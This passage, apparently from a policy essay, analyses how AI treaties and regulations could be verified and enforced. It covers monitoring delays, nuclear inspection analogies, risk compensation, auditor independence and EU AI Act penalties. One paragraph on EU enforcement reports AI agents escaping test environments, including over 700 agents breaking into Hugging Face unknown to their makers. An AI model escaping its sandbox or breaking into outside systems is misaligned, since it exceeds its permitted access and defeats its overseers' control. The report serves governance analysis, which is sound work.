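Extreme danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Gan's it can make deterrence impossible. This is because the models make different assumptions about racing alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's, one firm racing alone creates as much danger as two, and its only reward is a larger profit until disaster strikes. In Gan's example, a country that breaks out alone faces half the risk it would face in a race and may win complete control. Which model fits better depends on whether leaders believe they could control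 what they build, which also determined whether a race to superintelligence was a trust dilemma.

### When faster monitoring can do harm

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh look at how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground, and it remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one example, this equilibrium exists only when the average delay is more than 15 units of time. With shorter delays, each firm would still like the other to stop first, so development goes somewhat too far, but the expected excess shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

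The result changes if a firm suspects that its rival might keep racing no matter what. The firms can then end the race either by both stopping at an agreed time or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster news makes it safer to stop first. But it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring the agreed time and racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

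In the paper's example, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. Stopping together is an equilibrium when the average delay is 3 units, but at 1 unit it no longer is, and the firms race to disaster. At half a unit, the delay is short enough for a firm to risk stopping first. Improving the monitoring from 3 units to 1 would therefore make matters worse, unless the delay fell further.

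The warning applies less strongly to a treaty, because a firm in this model can never restart once it has stopped. A country that paused and found that its rival had not could resume development, so it would risk less by going first. The parties could also make it harder for either side to wait for confirmation that the other had stopped, by having on-site inspectors watch both sides' main data centres shut down on the same day.

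### Quantity, time and probability in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have working rules for a similar timing problem. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

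| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal** | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| **The same, as oxides or other compounds** | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| **The same, in irradiated fuel** | The same | 1–3 months |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the processes and has built the other parts of the bomb. The estimates also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, so they are probably shorter than the real response window.

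According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium. Longer detection times may be acceptable in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. Inspectors aim to detect both the sudden removal of a significant quantity and the slow removal of small amounts that add up to one.

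When the IAEA plans inspections for a particular state, it can set a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period, rather than aiming for certainty. Individual checks are also probabilistic. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects.

An AI agreement could set its goals in the same form. It would take 16 H100 chips about two years to reach the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At the same efficiency, 160 chips would need about ten weeks and 1,600 about one week. The parties could treat 160 undeclared chips as a significant quantity and require, for example, a 50 per cent chance of finding them within ten weeks. Reaching the ceiling would not by itself give a violator a decisive lead, so the parties would have more time than this to respond,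 but nobody yet knows how much more.

The nuclear figures depend on physics and chemistry, which do not change, but the time needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 160 chips ten weeks to train today would take the same chips a little over three weeks next year. The parties would have to update their detection deadlines as often as they update the compute threshold.

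## When safety rules lead parties to take more risk elsewhere

An agreement can fail to make anyone safer even if inspectors catch violations in time, because a party can obey a safety rule and take more risk in ways the rule allows. Suppose a treaty requires a technique that halves the chance of an accident at any given scale of development. A developer that feels safer may then train bigger models or release them sooner, and so lose part of the benefit. This is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a measure has made each unit of risky activity safer. It differs from cheating, since the developer breaks no rule and inspectors have nothing to report. It also differs from moral hazard, where a party takes more risk because someone else would bear the loss.

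### What happened when cars became safer

Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after a study of American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety features compulsory. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence that drivers had begun to take more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that the rules had not reduced deaths. In his account, more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car offset the benefit to the people inside it (Robertson, 1977, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*).

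Others disputed the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some compensation, but the engineering benefits seemed to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

Sheehan-Connor (2014) points out in *Do Behavioral Responses Offset Improved Vehicle Safety?* that safer cars attract different drivers, which is one reason for the disagreement. If careful people are the first to buy cars with airbags, those cars will have fewer accidents even if the airbags do nothing. National or state totals cannot separate the effect of the airbags from the effect of who buys the cars.

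Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with these devices. After allowing for this, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had probably used the extra safety to travel faster.

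The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of an evident injury by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from a 70 per cent reduction to a 30 per cent increase, which is consistent with drivers offsetting all of the airbags' benefit or none of it. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Winston and colleagues also cite more direct evidence of changed behaviour, such as a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely.

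Racing drivers gain more from extra speed than commuters do, so their behavior may be a better guide to a technology race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties.

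*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more optimistic about ordinary traffic, citing an official estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 American lives a year for four decades. Such estimates can overstate the benefit if they assume that people would have driven the same way without the device. Winston and colleagues raise this objection to a similar claim about airbags. Still, increased risk-taking probably cancels only part of the safety gain in ordinary driving, though it may cancel all of it in a race.

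### Why the payoff from speed matters

A small model shows what determines the size of the effect. A party chooses a speed of development x, which could also stand for the scale of its training runs or of its deployment. Each unit of speed is worth a. The chance of disaster is (1 − u)hx²/2, where h is the basic hazard and u is the share of it that a safety measure removes. A disaster costs the party L, so it chooses x to maximise

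ax − (1 − u)hLx²/2

Because the danger grows with the square of speed, going twice as fast is four times as risky. The party speeds up until one more unit of speed would add as much expected loss as benefit, which happens at x = a/[(1 − u)hL]. With a = 0.5, h = 0.1 and L = 10, all invented for illustration, the results are:

| Hazard removed (u) | Speed chosen | Chance of disaster | Party's payoff |
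|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 1.25% | 0.125 |
| **0.25** | 0.67 | 1.67% | 0.167 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| **0.75** | 2 | 5% | 0.5 |

If the party had kept its original speed, removing half the hazard would have cut the chance of disaster to about 0.6 per cent. Instead, the party doubles its speed, which doubles the chance of disaster from its original level to 2.5 per cent. This choice is rational for the party because its payoff also doubles. But a second country that would suffer just as much from a disaster, and gains nothing from the first country's speed, is worse off than before the safety measure.

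The increase in risk depends on an assumption that each extra unit of speed is worth as much as the last. The next table shows what happens when a measure removes half the hazard and the benefit takes other forms. (Only differences in the benefit matter, so it can be negative.)

| Benefit from speed | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5x**, every unit worth the same | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| **0.5 ln(x)**, every doubling worth the same | 2.5% | 2.5% |
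| **−0.5/x**, levelling off towards a maximum | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| **0.5x**, but speed cannot exceed 0.5 | 1.25% | 0.6% |

With the logarithmic benefit, compensation cancels the safety gain exactly for any u. If the benefit levels off faster, some of the gain remains. All of it remains if the party is already at a limit, for instance because it cannot obtain more chips.

With a higher ceiling on speed, a small safety advance can raise risk even though a large one would lower it. If speed cannot exceed 1, removing half the hazard doubles the risk from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent, as before. The party can then go no faster, so removing more of the hazard lowers the risk. Removing three-quarters brings it back to 1.25 per cent, and removing nine-tenths brings it down to 0.5 per cent.

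For AI, much depends on whether the rewards for speed diminish. A company may gain little from a model slightly better than its customers need. A state hoping for a decisive lead may value each step towards it at least as much as the last, so its behaviour would be closer to the case in the first row of the table.

### Which penalties curb compensation

Suppose the safety measure that removes half the hazard costs the party 0.2 but raises its payoff, before that cost, by only 0.125. The party would rather skip the measure unless it faces an expected penalty of at least 0.075 for doing so. If inspectors detect a missing measure 25 per cent of the time, the penalty on detection must be at least 0.3.

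The party now adopts the measure, and inspectors find it fully compliant. But the party also doubles its speed, so the penalty has raised the chance of disaster from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent. Neither a penalty of 3 or 30 nor better detection would make any further difference, because the party incurs no penalty as long as the measure is in place, however fast it goes.

Penalties curb risk compensation only if they depend on speed or on the resulting risk. If the party expects a penalty of t per unit of speed, its best speed with the measure in place falls from 1 to 1 − 2t. An expected penalty of 0.146 per unit lowers speed to about 0.71 and returns the risk to its original 1.25 per cent. An expected penalty of 0.25 brings speed back to 0.5 and halves the original risk. If inspectors discover the party's true speed only a quarter of the time, the penalties imposed must be four times as large,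 or about 0.59 and 1 per unit.

A ceiling on speed can achieve the same result and may be easier to write into a treaty. Before the safety measure, a ceiling of 0.5 does not constrain the party, because it would choose that speed anyway. Once the measure is in use, the party would prefer a speed of 1, and breaking the ceiling would gain it an extra 0.0625. Because the measure gives the party this reason to break the ceiling, the parties should expect to need closer inspection or a larger penalty for violations after it is introduced.

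The most direct approach is to penalise total risk. If the party faced an expected penalty of 10 times the chance of disaster it created, equal to the expected harm to the second country, it would choose a speed of 0.5 and a risk of about 0.6 per cent. It would still speed up if the technology became safer, but only as far as the benefit justified the danger to both countries.

Limits on risk also reward safety work. Under a risk limit of 1.25 per cent, the safety measure is worth 0.104 to the party, because adopting it lets the party go faster without exceeding the limit. Under a speed limit of 0.5, the measure is worth only 0.0625. A party facing a cost of 0.08 would therefore adopt it voluntarily under the risk limit but not under the speed limit. But a limit on risk, unlike a cap on compute, would be very hard to verify.

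A practical agreement would therefore pair its safety standard with a cap on speed or scale. The MIRI draft does this by requiring approved methods for medium-sized training runs and banning the largest ones. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose leaves developers more room to offset safety gains by taking more risk, since a developer that passes its audits can continue to scale up. The treaty's safety institutes could correct for this by assessing the total risk of a developer's plans, including how many models it will train and how widely it will use them, before letting it proceed.

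### Moving effort away from what inspectors check

Parties may also take more risk in one activity because they have to spend more on making another safe. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for tasks an employer can measure lead workers to neglect the tasks it can't measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

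The same could happen in an AI company with ten safety staff. Suppose five work on training runs, which inspectors check, and five on the internal use of unreleased models, which they do not. For illustration, assume the risk from each activity is 5 per cent divided by the number of staff working on it, so each carries a risk of 1 per cent and the total is 2 per cent. If the agreement requires eight people on training runs and the company hires nobody, the risk there falls to about 0.6 per cent, and inspectors would see only this improvement. But with two people left on internal use, the risk there rises to 2.5 per cent, bringing the total to 3.1 per cent.

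If the company had hired three more people, the total would have fallen to about 1.6 per cent. Rules that require additional effort are therefore safer than rules that let a company move its existing staff. The best remedy is to verify both activities. If that is impossible, Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests putting less pressure on the activity inspectors can see, since in this example requiring eight people is worse than requiring none.

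Safety effort can also shift from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer invests in safety first, then the specialist does, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product.

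In the paper's simplest example, with revenue split equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.4, then by the paper's formulas the developer invests nothing and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist does just enough to comply, so the final product's safety is 0.4, a fifth lower than without the rule. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way.

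The effect disappears if the rule covers both companies and is strict enough. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles from 0.5 to 1, and each company's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could rely on the other to do so. The model assumes penalties strict enough that everyone complies, and even then weak rules can reduce safety.

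What inspectors should cover is partly a political question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, describes how car makers promoted a view of road safety that covered drivers and road design but not car design. AI developers might likewise prefer an agreement under which inspectors examine finished models but not how companies use them internally.

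### When a rival's restraint makes risk look cheaper

Verification can encourage risk-taking in another way, by assuring a party that its rival is being careful. Suppose the danger depends on the combined speed of A and B, perhaps because both rely on the same limited defences against AI accidents. With the earlier numbers and no safety measure, A wants the combined speed to be 0.5. If A believes that B is moving at 0.25, it moves at 0.25 too. If inspectors then assure A that B has slowed to 0.1, A speeds up to 0.4. The chance of disaster stays at 1.25 per cent, and A gets a larger share of the benefits.

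The opposite happens if each party could cause a disaster independently. If B has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything whatever A does, A's precautions matter only half the time. If verified safety rules cut B's chance to 10 per cent, A's precautions matter 90 per cent of the time, so A has more reason to be careful. It's unclear which case fits AI better, and both may apply at once. A limit that binds both parties works in either case, but a concession by one party may not.

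### What models of AI races add

In the models so far, one party usually chose its speed without fearing defeat. Related models add a competitor. The preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

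In one example, one state is ahead, the two are only moderately hostile, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The states' behaviour then depends on how dangerous the powerful version is:

- Above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the other catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind still waits, but both will deploy the powerful version if it catches up.
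- Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

A technical advance that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous. Further progress would reduce the overall risk, because the states would already be using the powerful version and could not respond by choosing a riskier one. These figures also depend on the states settling on the safest equilibrium.

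In these results, hostility never makes a race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals deploy powerful versions even when they are very dangerous, so making these versions safer reduces the risk. States on better terms may still be holding back, and a small safety improvement could persuade them to deploy. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have so far not fielded because they fear terrible mistakes. They suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing safety results until they would reduce the danger substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer. An agreement with verified limits on deployment would give researchers less reason to wait, which strengthens the case for combining joint safety research with a pause.

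Robert Trager and four co-authors reach a milder conclusion with their safety-performance trade-off model. Modeling Cooperation, a group that has built an interactive version, explains that a safety breakthrough lets companies build equally capable systems at less risk, but also tempts them to build more capable ones to beat their competitors, which can wipe out the entire benefit. Total risk can also rise, but only under restrictive assumptions, and the group thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states can choose among only a few versions, so a slight change in safety can make them jump to a much riskier one. If real developers can adjust in smaller steps, a safety improvement seems less likely to increase risk than to reduce it by a disappointing amount.

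In both models, safety improvements most reliably reduce risk when developers are already close to the highest performance they can reach. Safety research may therefore achieve more among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones, which still have room to speed up. An enforced cap on training would remove that room by preventing careful companies from using their safety gains to build larger models.

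### What rivals know about each other

Inspections can also affect risk by revealing a rival's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that must sacrifice some performance to be safer. The winner deploys the technology, and any disaster harms both. The paper compares races in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both sides'.

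When states know each other's capabilities, the effect depends on how close they are. A state that is far behind may try less hard, which allows the leader to be careful. If the two are nearly level, both take more risks with safety. Suppose even the smallest lead decides the race, and losing is 0.9 times as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, a leader that is ahead by 0.45 chooses a 50 per cent chance of safe deployment, while one that is ahead by only 0.09 chooses 10 per cent.

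On average, openness is safer unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

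Risk also rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because both conduct dangerous tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. If the loss is again 0.9 and no state knows its own or anyone else's capability, each chooses up to 45 per cent less safety when responsibility is shared equally.

For an AI agreement, the results suggest that inspectors should be careful about what they publish. Two nearly equal rivals who both expect a decisive lead may behave more dangerously if a report shows exactly how close they are. A report confirming only that each has respected its limits would avoid this. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model an agreement, and they note that information can have a further benefit when each state can make its restraint depend on the other's actions.

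### Cheaper and dearer computing

An agreement may change the price of computing power by restricting chip sales or by offering members access to shared data centres. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such changes affect safety when competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When computing power becomes cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes, so the overall effect on safety is uncertain.

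Whether more expensive computing improves safety depends on how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent and spending on safety stays the same. For identical developers, more expensive computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how strongly safety responds to computing power and β measures how strongly performance does. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Doubling the computing power used for both safety and performance then lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5, but raises them by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5.

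Restricting chips could increase risk if safety research needed a lot of computing power and more capable systems were not much harder to control. Restrictions help if control becomes rapidly harder as systems become more capable. A treaty could reduce the uncertainty about the effect of restrictions by exempting verified safety research, if inspectors could tell it from other work.

Subsidies are similarly hard to judge. If performance and safety conflict strongly, helping a weaker developer catch up can start a race in which both cut corners on safety, so Jensen and colleagues find it safer to help the more productive one. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because that developer can win and still spend heavily on safety, but two great powers would be unlikely to agree on which of them should receive it.

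### Whether AI developers compensate

No study seems to have measured risk compensation by AI developers. The AI literature instead contains models, analogies and warnings. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that safety features such as seat belts can lead people to behave more riskily, but it does not measure a similar response in AI. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI systems more transparent, acknowledges that the work it describes might make people worry less about deceptive AI and encourage companies or countries to race harder. It gives no evidence that this has happened.

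*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more radical argument, that safety measures can do harm even if no one becomes more reckless. It compares AI development to a climber who will eventually fall. Chalk improves her grip, but she then falls from a greater height. Likewise, a safety measure does harm if it is certain to delay the first serious failure until AI is more powerful, and if failures are worse when AI is more powerful. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it is no longer persuasive if the measure might prevent the failure altogether or if the parties limit how powerful AI becomes in the meantime.

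Risk compensation would be difficult to measure for the same reason as with cars. Cautious companies may adopt a new safety technique first, so their good record would be weak evidence about the technique's effect. Researchers would also need to know how fast a company would have developed its models without the technique.

An agreement could help show whether a required safety measure leads parties to take more risk elsewhere by introducing it on different dates for different kinds of training run. Inspectors could then compare changes in the size and number of runs in each group, and in the time between training and release. If development sped up only where the measure applied, the parties would have evidence of risk compensation and a reason to tighten the cap. They would need to record these figures before the measure took effect, since companies might not be able to reconstruct them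 later.

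## Applying the agreement to firms

Companies do most AI training, so a state bound by a treaty has to give its own companies a reason to comply. The threat of losing the treaty's benefits affects a company only if its government passes the pressure on through licences, inspections and penalties.

### When a state answers for its companies

Under general international law, to hold a state responsible for a company's conduct, other states usually have to show that its government directed the conduct or failed to take reasonable steps against it. A treaty can set a stricter rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those companies.

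The choice of rule affects the detection probability p. Suppose inspectors catch 30 per cent of companies' violations but can prove the government's involvement in only half of those cases. If the state answers only for violations it knew about, p is 15 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed in the running example (with δ = 0.8 and no penalty), so a government could let its company cheat and claim ignorance. If the state answers for every violation by its companies, p is 30 per cent.

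Strict responsibility also punishes honest governments whose companies deceive them. If a company cheats without its government's knowledge in 5 per cent of periods, inspectors will find against an innocent government in 1.5 per cent of periods. These findings act as false alarms and raise the required p to about 28 per cent, so the rule only narrowly deters cheating in this example.

A treaty could soften the rule by excusing a government that reports the violation, stops it and punishes the company within a set time. A fine alone should not be enough, because the money goes into the government's own treasury and the country keeps the forbidden model. The government should therefore be excused only if the model is deleted or placed under joint control.

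### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had put the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign officials would learn fewer of the companies' technical secrets.

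The sanction is loss of market access. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the US regulator can bar all of a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. Even a careful airline then loses its American routes, so it has a reason to press its government for better oversight.

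In one version of the proposal, governments would license

- the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips.

Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report who was training frontier models. To evade these rules, a company that rents chips from a data centre would have to deceive its supplier as well as the regulator. For countries that cannot afford their own regulator, the organization could offer to monitor companies, while the home government would still impose the penalties.

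Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions themselves a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate. Governments would need political will to change the rules and avoid punishing a violator, whereas normally they need it to impose the punishment. But if a few large markets left, others might follow, and the stronger arrangement could collapse.

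The threat must also outweigh what a country gains by violating openly. In the running example, a lone violator gets 5 per period instead of 3. A government that has already lost its certificate will return to compliance only if trade with the certified countries is worth more than 2 per period to it. That may well be true of a small exporting country, but it is less likely for the United States or China, which have large home markets and would expect their trading partners to give way first.

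### Shielding a national champion

A government that shares in the commercial and military gains of its leading AI company has little incentive to catch it cheating. It might grant licences too easily, warn the company before inspections or call the evidence a state secret. The certification plan is vulnerable to this because it leaves inspection of the most advanced companies to their home governments. It also covers only civilian AI, since Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore move a forbidden project into its armed forces.

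International auditors could test a national regulator by repeating a random sample of its inspections. Other countries could also run their own checks on the regulator, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization. Neither check works without access to companies' sites, so a country that refuses access should lose its certificate for that alone.

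Governments can also protect their companies from regulators abroad. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A company that expects such threats to work will be less deterred by fines.

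### Would the EU's fines deter a leading developer?

The EU's AI Act contains some of the strongest penalties AI companies now face. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

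As in the repeated game, a company complies only if its expected loss from cheating is at least as large as its gain. Assuming the Commission detects 30 per cent of violations and always imposes the maximum fine, the expected fine is 0.9 per cent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million and the expected fine €180 million.

Suppose that the company's revenue doubles every year, that half of any extra revenue is profit, and that cheating brings all of the company's growth forward. A head start of nine or ten days would earn it as much as the expected fine. A head start of one month would earn it about 3 per cent of turnover, so the fine would only just deter it even if detection were certain.

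Early revenue may be the smaller part of the gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several AI companies competing for commercial leadership. In his illustrative example, three evenly matched companies each have a one-third chance of winning, while a company a year ahead of the other two has a 55 per cent chance. By his formula, a one-month lead adds 1.7 percentage points to a company's chance. If the prize is worth five years' turnover, that month is worth about 8.4 per cent of a year's turnover, more than nine times the expected fine. At 30 per cent detection, the fine would have to be 28 per cent of turnover to deter. The present ceiling is high enough only if the prize is worth no more than about half a year's turnover.

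Other remedies could cost a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)). If the company in the example earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe and lost that market for a year, it would lose profit equal to 12.5 per cent of its turnover. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is about 3.8 per cent of turnover, four times the expected fine. European customers would also lose the product, so the Commission might hesitate to use this power against a widely used model.

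Personal liability would affect the people who decide whether to cheat. Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executives may keep the rewards of winning. At the same detection rate, a personal loss of about €17 million would deter an executive who expected to gain €5 million from a successful violation, far less than the €600 million fine on the company. The law would have to stop the company from reimbursing its executives, and a European court might still be unable to reach those who live abroad. Executives facing ruin would also have more reason to hide evidence, which could lower the detection rate.

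### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine companies for misleading answers and can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

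On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. In one of them, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wanted to know how many such incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She said that companies must report incidents and had done so, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

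Self-reporting therefore gives a lower p than the legal duty suggests. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, and to escalate to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

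Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agents' attacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. She describes the AI Office as investigating the two companies, but three weeks later Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Coverage up to early December seems to mention no fine or market ban under the new powers.

### The White House Accord

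American developers have made their most prominent recent commitment voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, each company should have

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
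- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, so F in the compliance condition is zero. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation, and perhaps stricter laws later, but only if someone found out. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit reports, and it leaves open who counts as independent and what the board must do about a serious finding.

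Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the accord's wording. Its writer worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates agreements with companies to reduce national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The writer says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only for the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards.

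Better wording would make violations easier to identify. For example, a company could promise to give an outside auditor access to every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute before the company's own staff use it. An inspector could then check the dates. The accord does allow that its steps might later become law, and on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, as Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

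### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois requires audits by law, but a required audit can still be dishonest. If a company selects and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the contract after an unwelcome report.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, run with the state's environmental regulator. Of 473 plants, 233 entered the new system. Each received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured some emissions to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

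Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent did. Even if every reported violation was real, audits caught at most 12 per cent of violating plants. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

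The same four economists then tested more frequent inspections by the regulator itself, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). In a trial of 960 plants, inspections roughly doubled for half of them, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than those inspectors chose themselves, and the regulator tended to reserve its costly penalties for extreme cases. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

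This result qualifies the case for selecting data centres by lottery. More visits deter violations only if inspectors find something that the authorities are willing to punish. An AI inspectorate could guarantee every site a minimum chance of a random visit, to protect against favouritism, and send its remaining inspectors to sites where other evidence looks suspicious.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI safety because a second engineer can repeat the measurement. AI auditors could repeat a capability test or recount chip-hours, but even honest auditors would often disagree about whether a model was safe. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would still remove their reason to please the company. That reason would partly return if there were few qualified auditors, since many of them might hope to work for the companies later.

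### Paying auditors to be vigilant

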